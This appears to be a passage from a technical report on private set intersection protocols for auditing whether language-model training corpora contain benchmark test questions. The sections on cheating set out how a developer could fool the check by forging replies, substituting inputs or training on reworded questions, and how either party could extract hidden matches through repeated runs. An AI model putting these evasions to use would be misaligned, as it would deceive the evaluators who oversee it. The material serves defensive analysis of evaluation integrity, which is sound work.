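Zhang and colleagues, who work at Stanford University, also designed a procedure for measuring overlap when the training data is private but the test is public:

1. The evaluator publishes the test sets, a program that measures overlap and a program that adds up the results.
2. The developer runs the measuring program on its training corpus and returns an overlap score for every question, with separate scores for the question and the answer.
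3. The evaluator combines these into a figure for each test set and publishes only that.

The measurement used 13-grams and the benchmarks in HELM, Stanford's public collection of language model tests. The program loads the test set's n-grams into a lookup table, then reads through the corpus and marks every n-gram it finds in the table.

PSI would replace this lookup, the only step that requires the test questions to be on the developer's computers in plain text, so the developer would no longer need to see them. The evaluator also wouldn't have to depend on the developer to report the matches. Cutting the texts beforehand and combining the scores afterwards would stay the same.

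The negotiations also indicate what developers might accept from a private check. Almost all were willing to share a score for each question, as long as the scores did not identify the questions or the matching n-grams. One would also share the n-grams. Another ran only an early version that gave a yes or no for each question. Circuit PSI could produce the shuffled list of scores that most of them accepted.

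The AI companies Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in a standard protocol, but it did not spread. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives for transparency. Writer ran the program over its pretraining and instruction data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets. So the protocol works when a developer is willing to use it, but PSI alone would not persuade others to do so.

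Few developers reported overlap in any form. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, counting results released before September 2024, and found adequate information for nine. Four had open training data that anyone could search. The developers of the other five had published a method and results, and three of them added information after Zhang and colleagues asked for it.

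More recent evidence is less direct but shows little sign of change. Spiesberger and colleagues found that reports on newer models either leave out decontamination or refer readers to older reports. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers. None addressed all five types of contamination used in the audit. The coders often disagreed about the details, so the audit is better evidence of patchy reporting than of any exact rate.

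### What the parties must agree in advance

In the Stanford protocol, one program processes both the questions and the corpus. With PSI, each side cuts up its own text on its own computers, and the pieces match only if both sides use exactly the same method. They need the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the same n and the same normalisation. They also need shared rules for cases that are easy to overlook, such as whether to keep line breaks in code, or how to write a formula that is in LaTeX on one side and plain text on the other.

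If the two parties processed their text differently, the protocol would still run without an error. For example, if the developer kept capital letters and the evaluator converted them to lowercase, the protocol would report few or no matches, just as it would for a clean corpus. To detect such mismatches, the parties could agree on a few hundred Wikipedia paragraphs as controls, which both would enter in their original form and process along with everything else. If the controls did not match, the parties would know that something had gone wrong. Controls would catch mistakes, but a dishonest developer could process them correctly and still leave out other text.

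PSI could also save space by using the arrangement from *Data Portraits*. The developer would divide its training documents into non-overlapping 50-character tiles, and the evaluator would take a 50-character string starting at every character of the test questions. The developer's set would be about fifty times smaller than if it also used a string starting at every character, but the comparison could miss copies shorter than 99 characters. If both sides used tiles, even a perfect copy could go undetected because the tiles might start at different places in the copied text.

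### False matches

Many matching n-grams have nothing to do with a leaked test. Zhang and colleagues compared a range of test sets with the Pile, the public training corpus, and sorted the overlaps they found. Some were real leaks, such as a MATH problem about a long alternating sum. Others were phrases that many texts share:

- The law school admission test has a stock question that starts "Which one of the following could be" and runs to fourteen words, enough to trigger a 13-gram rule.
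- Geometry problems explain that B is the area of the base and h the height.
- Programming tasks include the alphabet written out as a list, or the standard definition of a prime number.
- Tests built from news articles or novels share whole sentences with the originals.

Shared news text may still be a sign of derivative contamination, but it does not show that the model has seen the question. Even the admission test phrase is weak evidence that the corpus contains similar questions. An evaluator who saw only the number of matches could not distinguish these cases.

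Developers often deal with stock phrases by ignoring n-grams that are common in the corpus. OpenAI ignored 13-grams that occurred more than ten times when it filtered GPT-3's data, and Apple ignored n-grams that reached 1,000 occurrences. With PSI, only the developer could apply such a rule, because a set does not record how often an element occurs. The rule would also exclude a leaked question that appears many times in the corpus, treating it as a stock phrase. But in the experiments with the MATH test set, heavy repetition raised scores, while ten copies or fewer had little effect.

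A safer option is for the evaluator to remove stock phrases from its own set. It could download a public corpus, search it privately and drop any n-gram that is common there. Because the held-out questions have never been public, this would rarely remove the distinctive parts of a question.

### Missed matches

Paraphrases and translations keep a question's content but change its words, so an exact comparison misses them. Even light rewording defeats a 13-gram rule if it changes at least one word in every run of thirteen. The 2023 experiments showed that training on reworded test questions can raise scores dramatically. A real case followed in July 2026, involving an open model whose training mix included a lightly reworded version of GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

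Allowing for small changes in wording finds some matches that exact search misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search program that also matches similar words and allows for inserted or deleted ones. The researchers cut 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks into runs of 10 tokens and searched for them in FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its runs had a match. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. The approximate search added 36, and a manual check confirmed 29 of them.

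Of these 29 questions, 18 had small changes in wording or punctuation, such as an extra comma, and the other 11 had different numbers. For example, one MATH problem asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contained the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

Better normalisation would let ordinary PSI find many such cases. Deleting commas stops an extra comma from preventing a match, and replacing every number with the same placeholder makes the two versions of the MATH problem almost identical. The parties could also tolerate one changed word per n-gram by entering each 13-gram thirteen times, with a different word blanked out each time. Two 13-grams that differ in one word then share the version with that word missing. To detect translated questions, the evaluator could add translations of its questions to its set. Each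 of these steps makes the sets larger or produces more false matches.

None of this helps much when someone has rewritten the whole question. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for rewritten questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They used an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They embedded all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, selected the passages most similar to each test question, and had a language model judge whether each passage was a semantic duplicate of the question.

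They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they used from the programming contest site Codeforces. They then applied developers' published rules to the duplicate pairs:

| Rule | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13-grams | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, 50-character strings | 6.5% | 0.3% |
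| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

For these numbers, a passage counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, even if the two had no wording in common. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problems were different but had the same algorithm. Near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations, including those into another programming language, made up only 27% and 30%, respectively. MBPP asks for basic things like the volume of a sphere, so a large corpus would very likely contain the solutions.

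The Codeforces figure could also be too high because the judge accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates in a validation sample. Each problem had hundreds of candidates, and one error could be enough to mark it as having a duplicate. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. But the figure could instead be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and most of the pretraining data was not searched.

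Even so, material that falls outside a narrow definition of contamination can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues took 250 murder mysteries from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR and generated new stories with the same underlying logic for half of them. They fine-tuned three models on ordinary data with these stories mixed in, at a rate they estimated from the Olmo 3 corpus. The models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the mysteries than models trained without the stories. Reworded logic puzzles from another benchmark hardly helped. But where the effect occurs, leaving out the matched questions would not give an evaluator a clean score, because the unmatched ones would have become easier too.

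Synthetic data is likely to make the problem worse. Many developers now use language models to rewrite training text on a large scale, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's.

A model can also learn a text word for word even when an n-gram rule counts that text as absent from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on*, removed from a training corpus every sample that a model could complete, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the removed samples, partly because near-duplicates and short overlapping fragments remained. They also built training data that made a model complete a chosen text, although the data did not contain that text under any reasonable choice of n. A developer could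 use this technique to train on a test question, enter its real corpus in the comparison and still pass a check for exact matches.

### Fuzzy PSI

Fuzzy PSI looks for elements that are close to each other instead of identical. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*, define it for points, each of which is a list of $d$ numbers. The receiver learns which of the sender's points lie within a distance $\delta$ of at least one of its own. Their protocols support the family of distances

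$$L_p(q,w) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |q_i - w_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $q$ and $w$ are the two points. With $p = 1$, the distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. With $p = 2$, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the largest single difference, written $L_\infty$. The points (3, 5) and (5, 4) differ by 2 and 1, so their distance is 3 under $L_1$, about 2.24 under $L_2$ and 2 under $L_\infty$. Other protocols use the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two strings of the same length differ.

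Embedding vectors fit this definition. If the parties scale every vector to length 1, the squared $L_2$ distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.63, and the parties could set $\delta$ to that value.

Comparing every question with every passage would take too long, so most protocols work in two phases. The first phase, a coarse mapping, finds pairs of points that might be close. In protocols for points with few coordinates, the parties divide the space into a grid and check for exact matches between cell labels. The second phase privately tests the actual distance between the points in each candidate pair and removes pairs that are too far apart. Hao and colleagues built two such tests, one from an OPRF and one from oblivious transfer.

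The coarse mapping is difficult because two close points can fall on opposite sides of a cell boundary. One party therefore has to consider neighbouring cells as well, up to $2^d$ of them for points with $d$ coordinates. That is 256 cells for points with eight coordinates and about 18 quintillion for points with 64. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) describes this exponential growth as prohibitive in high dimensions. Embedding vectors usually have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

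Hao and colleagues avoid the exponential growth in overhead for longer lists, and tested their protocols with 16 to 64 coordinates. In exchange, they assume that the points within each party's set are so far apart that, in every coordinate, the intervals extending $\delta$ on either side of the points' values do not overlap.

Text embeddings cannot meet this condition. Every coordinate of a vector of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. With $\delta$ at 0.63, each interval is 1.26 wide, so only two points would fit. A set of a million passages would need a $\delta$ of about one millionth, which is too small to find paraphrases. Some earlier protocols require separate intervals in only one coordinate, but two passages would still have to differ there by more than 1.26, which rarely happens when a vector's length is spread over hundreds of coordinates. This kind of fuzzy PSI is therefore better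 suited to matching fingerprints and locations than to matching text by meaning.

Locality-sensitive hashing is another way to do the coarse mapping. The parties choose 40 random planes through the origin and record which side of each plane a vector lies on, which gives 40 bits that ordinary PSI can compare. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 agree on any one bit about 80% of the time, so they agree on all 40 only about once in 10,000 attempts. With 10,000 different sets of planes, the parties would find about 65% of such pairs, but the developer would have to enter every passage into the PSI 10,000 times. With 100 sets of 16 planes, they would find more than 90%. But a billion passages with unrelated vectors would then produce about 1.5 million chance matches for every question, and the parties would have to test each one privately.

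A working fuzzy protocol would also reveal more than exact PSI, in which the evaluator already knows any text that matches. In Hao and colleagues' definition, the receiver learns the sender's point, so the evaluator would get the vector of a passage it has never seen. The developer might insist on a version that reveals only which questions had a close match.

Close vectors do not prove contamination. In the Olmo 3 data, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8 the share was only 60% to 85%. The closest passage was a duplicate for only 28% of the Codeforces problems, and other duplicates appeared further down the list. Spiesberger and colleagues could identify the duplicates because their judge read both texts. Fuzzy PSI compares only distances, though a model running inside protected hardware could read both texts without showing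 either to the other side.

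## What do semi-honest and malicious security guarantee?

The protocols described so far work if the evaluator and the developer both follow every step correctly. A developer under examination may have reasons to deviate, as may an evaluator who is curious about the corpus. Cryptographers state what a protocol guarantees in such cases by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement that is secure by definition.

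### The trusted go-between

Suppose the evaluator gives its questions, and the developer gives its passages, to a go-between who never lies, leaks or makes mistakes. The go-between tells the evaluator which questions are in both sets and tells the developer nothing. Cryptographers call this the ideal world. A real protocol, which has no go-between, is secure if neither party can learn or influence more than it could in the ideal world.

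Even with this guarantee, the evaluator learns something about the corpus, since the go-between also tells it about the matches. The guarantee doesn't hide the size of the sets either. Lindell (2017) notes in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on proofs of this kind, that some information about input length always leaks.

To prove that a protocol's messages reveal nothing extra, cryptographers describe a program, called a simulator, that produces a fake record of the run using only what the receiving party would have in the ideal world, namely its own set and its result. If no feasible computation can distinguish the fake record from a real one, then anything the party can work out from the real messages, it could also have worked out from its set and result alone.

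In Diffie-Hellman PSI, the developer receives one number per question. A simulator can fake this list by picking random numbers, because the developer cannot tell a question raised to an unknown exponent from a random number. The developer therefore learns only how many questions there are.

The evaluator receives two lists, the reply to its own numbers and the numbers for the developer's passages. Its simulator is given the questions and which of them matched. The simulator picks its own exponent, uses it to compute the reply and the entries for the matching questions, and fills the rest of the developer's list with random numbers. In the earlier example modulo 23, the simulator would be given the match on 3 and would use random numbers in place of those for 8 and 6. With numbers of realistic size, the evaluator could not tell the simulated lists from the real ones, so it learns nothing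 from the real lists about the passages that did not match.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Both arguments assume that the parties follow the instructions. A semi-honest party follows them and uses its true set, but it keeps every message and tries to learn more from the messages than it should. Semi-honest security protects against such a party. Lindell calls this a very weak model, because a party that departs from the instructions at all, even by choosing its random numbers non-randomly, may be able to break the protocol completely.

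A malicious party may do anything computationally feasible. The term covers programming errors that send wrong values as well as fraud. The simulator's task is harder here because a malicious party may ignore its true set. The simulator has to determine from the party's behaviour which set would have had the same effect, give that set to the go-between, and make the rest of the fake record agree with the answer. If it can do this for every feasible strategy, a cheating party can achieve only what it could have achieved by giving some set to the go-between.

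The ideal world for malicious parties also lets a party stop the run early. Lindell explains that two parties cannot, in general, guarantee that both get a result. The definition therefore lets a cheating party see its own result first and then decide whether the other party gets one. If only the evaluator receives a result, the developer cannot check whether the result is bad before stopping the run. It can still stop without knowing the result, so the evaluator should never treat an unfinished run as evidence of no contamination.

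### Cheating in the Diffie-Hellman protocol

The basic Diffie-Hellman protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, and a developer can falsify its result with almost no effort. In the earlier example, the honest reply was 16, 12, 18, and the evaluator compared that reply with the list 12, 2, 8 and found the match at 12.

Now suppose the developer makes up the reply 9, 3, 6. None of these numbers is in the list 12, 2, 8, so the evaluator concludes that the sets have nothing in common. It cannot detect the fraud, because it does not know the developer's exponent and the correct reply would have looked just as random.

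The developer can also cheat without making up numbers. It answers the evaluator with the exponent 5, as before, but prepares its own list with the exponent 7. It then sends 2, 12, 3, which the evaluator turns into 8, 3, 4. None of these three results appears in 16, 12, 18, even though each comes from a real text.

The control paragraphs suggested earlier, which both sides enter to test their text processing, would expose both tricks because the controls would also fail to match. But the developer could use the correct exponent throughout and replace only the entries for passages it wants to hide, so that the controls still match and the hidden passages don't.

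An evaluator can also cheat to learn which questions matched, even when the developer shuffles its reply to reveal only the number of matches. The evaluator is supposed to use one secret exponent for all its questions, but it uses a different one for each. It then tries to cancel each exponent on each number in the shuffled reply. A matching question's number turns into an entry in the developer's list only when the evaluator cancels the right exponent, which identifies the question. For 500 questions this takes 250,000 attempts, which a computer can make quickly. The developer cannot detect the cheating because it sees only random-looking numbers. Miao and colleagues describe the underlying weakness, which is that a party can slip an extra exponent into a number and remove it later.

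### How a protocol can hold each party to one set

Maliciously secure protocols are designed so that every possible message corresponds to some set. For small sets, Rosulek and Trieu achieve this by doing without the separate reply that the developer falsified in the example. With the evaluator as the party that receives the result, their protocol runs as follows:

1. The developer picks a secret exponent $a$ and sends $g^a$, where $g$ is a public number.
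2. The evaluator picks a separate secret exponent $b$ for each question and computes $g^b$. It then finds a polynomial $P$ that passes through these values, in a publicly scrambled form, at the points given by the questions' hashes. It sends the coefficients of $P$.
3. For each passage, the developer evaluates $P$ at the passage's hash, unscrambles the result and raises it to the power $a$. This gives a key, which it hashes together with the passage. It sends all these hashes in random order.
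4. The evaluator computes the key $(g^a)^b$ for each question, hashes it together with the question and looks for the result in the developer's list.

If a passage is identical to a question, $P$ gives the developer the right $g^b$, and both sides compute the key $g^{ab}$. For any other passage, $P$ gives a number whose exponent the evaluator does not know, so the evaluator cannot recognise the final hash.

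The developer can still put junk in its list, but a junk entry matches nothing, so it has the same effect as leaving a passage out. To produce an entry that can match, the developer has to hash a particular passage with the correct key. The simulator in the proof observes these hash calculations and extracts the developer's set from them. This step models the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose values nobody can predict without querying each one separately.

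The polynomial limits the evaluator in a similar way. If it has $n$ coefficients, the evaluator can make it pass through $n$ points of its choice, and only a limited number of others will fit by chance. The exception is a constant polynomial, which would give every passage the same key. An evaluator who knew that key could test unlimited guesses offline, as it could with a published list of ordinary hashes. The developer therefore checks for a constant polynomial and stops if it receives one.

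Polynomials become slow for large sets, so Pinkas and colleagues instead use PaXoS, the data structure described earlier. The evaluator fills it so that looking up any of its questions returns that question's hash. The evaluator then enters the structure into the oblivious transfers, which include a check that the evaluator's values are consistent. The developer looks up each of its passages. If the lookup returns the passage's hash, both sides can compute the same final value. Otherwise the developer's secret string hides the value from the evaluator, as in the earlier protocol based on oblivious transfer.

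Pinkas and colleagues point out that the semi-honest and malicious versions of their protocol differ only in the parameters of a code. For about a million items, the semi-honest version uses 80-bit hashes in the structure, and the malicious version uses hashes of 134 to 217 bits. Longer hashes make it harder for the evaluator to find extra texts that happen to fit the structure.

### How many extra items a party can enter

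Neither protocol limits the evaluator to the number of items it declares. In Rosulek and Trieu's protocol, the developer can't exceed its declared number, because each hash it sends can stand for only one passage. But an evaluator could compute a huge number of hashes and look for a polynomial that passes through more of them than the number of items it declared. For 1,024 declared items, the proof limits the evaluator to about 8,200 items, even if it computes $2^{107}$ hashes. For PaXoS, the corresponding limit is between 4.8 and 12 times the declared number, depending on the length of the hashes.

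The proofs guarantee these limits, but a real evaluator would probably gain much less. Han and colleagues note that in protocols of the PaXoS type, an evaluator can fill the spare room in the data structure with almost no extra work. PaXoS has about 2.4 places per item, so an evaluator that declares 44,000 n-grams (500 questions of 88 n-grams each) could test up to about 106,000. To test more, it would have to search a vast pool of texts for combinations that happen to fit. It could not choose these texts freely, and few of them would be worth testing.

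The flaw that Han and colleagues found in the proof of the vector-OLE protocol concerns this same limit. Raghuraman and Rindal (2022), in *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE*, improved the data structure but kept the hash length that the proof had wrongly justified, so the attack also applies to their protocol. One fix is to limit the evaluator's time. The developer starts the run by sending a random value that both sides must include in every hash, so the evaluator can't start its search early. The developer then aborts the run if the evaluator takes too long to answer.

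A developer that wants to cap how many passages an evaluator can test should therefore apply the cap to the protocol's proven limit, not to the number the evaluator declares.

### What the extra protection costs

For ordinary PSI, in which the evaluator learns which items match, malicious security now costs little extra time. The figures below come from the papers that introduced each protocol and compare its malicious version with its semi-honest one on a fast network:

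| Protocol | Items in the two sets | Extra time | Extra data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial Diffie-Hellman | 256 and 256 | 3% | 64% |
| Polynomial Diffie-Hellman | 1,048,576 and 1,048,576 | 2% | 52% |
| Polynomial Diffie-Hellman | 65,536 and 1,048,576 | 2% | 183% |
| PaXoS | 65,536 and 65,536 | 9% | 24% |
| PaXoS | 1,048,576 and 1,048,576 | 4% | 23% |
| Vector-OLE | 1,048,576 and 1,048,576 | 15% | 9% |

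The vector-OLE figures predate the discovery of the flaw, so a corrected version may perform differently.

The third row is the closest to a contamination check because one set is much larger than the other. The malicious version takes about as long as the semi-honest one but sends nearly three times as much data. Each hash the developer sends has to be 256 bits long instead of about 80, so that the developer cannot find two passages with the same hash and enter both as one. With a large corpus, these hashes make up most of the traffic. Rindal and Schoppmann argue that 128 bits are enough, which would halve the data sent for hashes.

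The gap used to be much wider. In Pinkas and colleagues' tests with about a million items, Rindal and Rosulek's 2017 malicious protocol took three times as long as the fastest semi-honest protocol. For 256 items, an older malicious version of Diffie-Hellman PSI took six times as long as the classic protocol. Rosulek and Trieu's malicious protocol is faster than the classic one at that size, but slower for a million items.

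Malicious security adds far more overhead if the evaluator may learn only the number of matches. In the protocols above, the evaluator hashes each question itself and therefore knows which ones match, so a protocol that reveals only a count cannot use this step. Miao and colleagues instead make the parties prove that they have applied their secret keys correctly, using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their protocol sends four to five times as much data as the best semi-honest version and costs about 25 times as much to run on rented computers, though the total was still only 13 cents for about a million items.

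Circuit PSI, which can reveal just a yes or no or a shuffled list of scores, is harder still to protect. Rindal and Schoppmann's circuit version has only semi-honest security, and Miao and colleagues found that earlier designs were difficult to upgrade to malicious security. General methods exist, but they require a lot of computation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of secure computation protocols, describes one called cut-and-choose. One party prepares many encrypted copies of the same computation, the other opens a random selection to check them, and the two parties run the rest. The usual level of security requires at least 40 copies.

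*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) reports measurements of another general method, used to verify a property of a small neural network. The malicious-security version took 3.2 times as long as the semi-honest version and sent about 8.7 times as much data. The ratios for circuit PSI could be quite different. But protection against cheating adds the most overhead to the forms of output that reveal least about a corpus, including the shuffled scores that most developers accepted in the Stanford negotiations.

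### Input substitution

The definition of malicious security allows input substitution, in which a party runs the protocol correctly on a set other than its true one. No cryptographic improvement to the protocol can remove this limit, because the go-between in the ideal world compares the sets it receives without checking where they came from. Lindell writes that a corrupted party may send "some other input of the same length", and that correctness under the definition depends on the input the party actually sent.

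In the example, a developer that wants to hide the item 3 can replace it with a harmless passage and then follow every instruction. The evaluator finds no match, just as it did when the developer made up its reply. With a maliciously secure protocol, the evaluator can be confident that "no match" is the right answer for the set the developer entered, but it still doesn't know whether the developer trained its model on that set.

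Switching to a maliciously secure protocol therefore does little to stop a developer that intends to deceive, because the developer can leave out the contaminated documents instead of falsifying messages. Leaving them out is also easier, since it requires no change to the software, and it creates no irregularity in the messages.

Malicious security does make substitution harder for a developer that doesn't know the test, because the developer has to choose its set without learning anything about the questions from the protocol. If it suspects that some questions have leaked but can't tell which, it would have to leave out whole sources, such as exam questions bought from a contractor, and might miss copies elsewhere. But a developer that deliberately trained on the test knows exactly what to remove.

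The evaluator can also substitute its input, because a maliciously secure protocol limits how many passages the evaluator can test but not which ones. NIST describes a variant called committed PSI, which ties a party to a particular set by letting it prove that it is using the same set as in an earlier run. This requires a protocol that already holds the party to one set, which the basic Diffie-Hellman protocol does not do.

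### When semi-honest security is enough

Semi-honest security is enough when both parties want the correct answer. For example, a developer might screen its data before training so that customers can trust the scores it reports. It would gain nothing by falsifying the comparison, and an evaluator who wants a clean test would have no reason to interfere. Both may still want to keep their data private, since files get copied and staff change jobs. Lindell gives a similar case, in which the parties essentially trust each other but want to be sure that no record of their input ends up elsewhere.

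A contract can also give the parties a reason to follow the protocol. Miao and colleagues mention legal agreements as one situation where semi-honest security might suffice. A contract works best if someone can later check whether the parties followed the protocol, for instance by inspecting the software and the records of the run. Without such a check, a made-up reply would be as hard to discover afterwards as during the run.

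Even partners who trust each other have little reason to settle for semi-honest security in ordinary PSI, because malicious security adds only a few percent to the running time and also protects against software errors that send wrong values. The choice matters more when the developer will reveal only a count or a threshold. In that case, an evaluator might reasonably accept a semi-honest protocol from a cooperative developer, but the developer would have to trust the evaluator not to turn the count into a list of matching items.

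## What does the result of the check give away?

A proof of security covers everything a protocol reveals except its result. In the ideal world, the go-between announces the number of matches, so a protocol that reveals this number counts as secure whatever a party can infer from it. A party learns little about any one question from a single count, but it can identify individual questions if it can run the protocol several times on sets chosen for that purpose.

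A developer can do this only if it learns the count. But even if only the evaluator receives the result, the developer can usually work it out once the evaluator publishes the percentage of questions that leaked.

### Finding a question by halving

Suppose a contractor has sold the developer 1,024 questions, and the developer knows that exactly one of them is also in the held-out set. The developer enters 512 of them in the first run. A count of 1 means the question is among those 512, and a count of 0 means it is among the rest. The developer then enters half of the remaining group in the next run, and repeats this until only one question is left, which takes ten runs in total. Testing the questions one at a time could take 1,023 runs.

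Malicious security doesn't prevent this, because the developer follows every instruction in the protocol. Matches from the rest of its corpus don't prevent it either. If other passages add seven matches to every run, the developer looks for a count of eight instead of one. This works only if the candidates have the same wording as the real questions and the evaluator keeps the held-out set unchanged between runs.

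The same idea works when several candidates match. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study this kind of attack on protocols that reveal only the size of an intersection. The attacker first gets the count for all its candidates, then splits them into two groups and runs the protocol on one. Subtracting that group's count from the total gives the count for the other group without another run. The attacker keeps splitting until each group's count is either zero (no candidates match) or the size of the group (all of them match).

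Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Output*, illustrate the search with six candidates, of which the first two match:

1. A run on all six gives a count of 2.
2. A run on the first three also gives 2, so none of the last three match.
3. A run on the first two gives 2, so both match and the third does not.

The search never takes more runs than there are candidates, and it takes far fewer when matches are rare. It takes the most when about half the candidates match, because large groups are then rarely all matches or all non-matches. *Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon and Tang, 2025) analyses a similar search on a more general protocol, in which the number of runs grows with the number of matches times the logarithm of the number of candidates. With halving, ten matches among 1,024 candidates would take at most about 100 runs.

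An evaluator might notice a developer that waits for each result before preparing its next set. Falzon and Tang also describe a method that fixes all the sets in advance. The attacker puts each candidate into a random selection of the runs. Every count then gives an equation in which each candidate is an unknown, 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. A hundred or so equations cannot normally determine 1,000 unknowns. But if only a few of the unknowns differ from zero, the equations almost certainly have just one such solution, and ordinary optimisation software can find it. For $k$ matches among $n$ candidates, Falzon and Tang used

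$$2k \log_2(n/k)$$

runs, which is 133 for ten matches among 1,000 candidates. In their tests on synthetic data, this was enough to recover everything without error.

### Sums can reveal more than counts

An evaluator that learns a sum as well as a count may need only one run to identify which questions matched. In the private intersection-sum protocol described earlier, an honest evaluator attaches only ones and zeros to its questions, but a dishonest one could attach 1 to the first question, 10 to the second and 100 to the third. From a sum of 110, it could then tell that the second and third questions matched and the first did not.

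Powers of two also work and need fewer digits. If the software handles sums of up to 64 bits, the evaluator can identify the matches among 64 questions in one run, and among 500 questions in eight. A developer that agreed to reveal only totals would then have revealed the complete list of matches.

The developer could demand a zero-knowledge proof that every attached value is 0 or 1. Falzon and Tang recommend such checks, but note that fitting these proofs to PSI protocols is still a research problem. After they reported their attacks to Google, the company updated the documentation of its public code to warn about running the protocol repeatedly on the same or similar sets.

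### What the experiments found

The experiments so far concern patients and shoppers, not test questions. Guo and colleagues simulated attacks in three settings and found between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other party's set on average. In the contact-tracing setting, the attacker collects anonymous tokens from the phones of passers-by and tries to identify which belong to people with COVID-19. The simulated attacker found 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs.

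That attack did better than plain halving because it grouped people by symptoms such as fever and cough, and groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one is infected need fewer splits. A developer could similarly group candidate questions by contractor, topic or source, since an evaluator that took one question from an exam paper may well have taken others.

The other two settings involved advertising. *Birds of a Feather Leak Together* (Tiwari, 2024), a summary of the study, reports that in one setting the attacker found 2.0 to 7.5 members among 512 to 2,048 targets in 15 to 60 runs. In the other, the attacker could run the protocol only once a day but still found four to eight members in 30 days.

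Jiang, Du and Yan (2024), in *AnonPSI*, found that splitting the candidates into equal halves is often a bad choice when the attacker has few runs. Suppose that three of eight candidates match and the attacker has one run left. Testing four candidates reveals the status of only 0.57 candidates on average, because a group of four is seldom all matches or all non-matches. Testing two raises the average to 0.93. Their program calculates the best split for every combination of group size, number of matches and remaining runs.

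Jiang and colleagues tested their attack on advertising records from the shopping site Taobao, including one brand with 22,615 buyers, of whom 4,762 had clicked on its advertisements. They also tested it on the COVID-19 test records of 255,668 people in Israel, with a limit of ten runs a day. On both datasets, it found more members than the attack by Guo and colleagues. When the attack used sums as well as counts, it could identify 3% of the people in a dataset within five runs. These results do not carry over directly to a contamination check with 1,000 questions, because the secret set is much smaller.

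Some protocols also reveal more than their stated result. Raguso and colleagues examined a protocol from Meta that matches customer records with several identifiers each, such as an email address and a phone number. To save time, it gives one party a shuffled copy of both sets, with each identifier replaced by a code that is the same wherever the identifier appears. That party can attack the protocol by giving each of its records an extra identifier taken from the next record, so that the records form a chain. It can then follow the chain through the shuffled copy, work out which code stands for which identifier, and decode the other party's records wherever they share an identifier with its own.

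This takes a single run, and the calculation took less than a second for up to 15,000 target records. Meta's developers told Raguso and colleagues that no production system uses the protocol. A contamination check could have a similar weakness if it kept each question's n-grams together, as a program must to calculate token overlap. The parties should therefore examine everything the protocol discloses as well as its final number.

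### The evaluator can search for other texts

The evaluator can misuse the check more easily than the developer can, because it may not need repeated runs. If the evaluator enters passages from a novel or a rival company's data instead of its test questions, it learns from one run of ordinary PSI which of them the developer trained on.

Revealing only the number of matches does little to stop an evaluator from checking whether other texts are in the developer's corpus. The 500-question test in the earlier example has 44,000 n-grams, and the same number could cover roughly 33,000 words of a novel. An evaluator who enters only n-grams from that novel and sees nearly all of them match can tell from the count alone that the novel, or a large part of it, is in the corpus.

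A publisher with this result would have evidence for a copyright claim. With personal data, Guo and colleagues note that disclosing a person's presence in an organisation's set may alone breach privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Jiang and colleagues add that absence can be sensitive too. For example, a publisher negotiating a licence would like to know that the developer does not yet have its archive.

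Apple met a similar objection in 2021, when it proposed using a form of PSI to compare users' iCloud photos with known images of child sexual abuse. *PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that critics feared Apple could learn about users' lawful photos by adding harmless images to its list or using different lists for different people. Apple eventually dropped the plan. Like Apple, an evaluator would hold a secret list that the other side has to take on trust.

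### Set sizes

Many PSI protocols also reveal the sizes of the sets. The size of the evaluator's set roughly indicates the length of the test. The size of the developer's set is the number of distinct passages in its corpus, which competitors would like to know. If the developer reruns the check after adding a new source, the increase in its set size shows roughly how much new text the source contributed.

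Either party can hide the exact size of its set by padding it with long random strings, which match nothing. An evaluator with 44,000 n-grams could pad its set to 65,536, so that the developer learns only the upper limit. The padding does not affect the result, but it makes the evaluator's set 49% larger. Rounding up to the next power of two could nearly double a developer's set of trillions of passages, so the developer would probably round up in smaller steps, which would hide less.

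Padding also weakens the developer's limit on what the evaluator may test. If the developer accepts 65,536 entries, it cannot tell whether the extra 21,536 are random strings or passages from a novel.

### Reporting only a threshold

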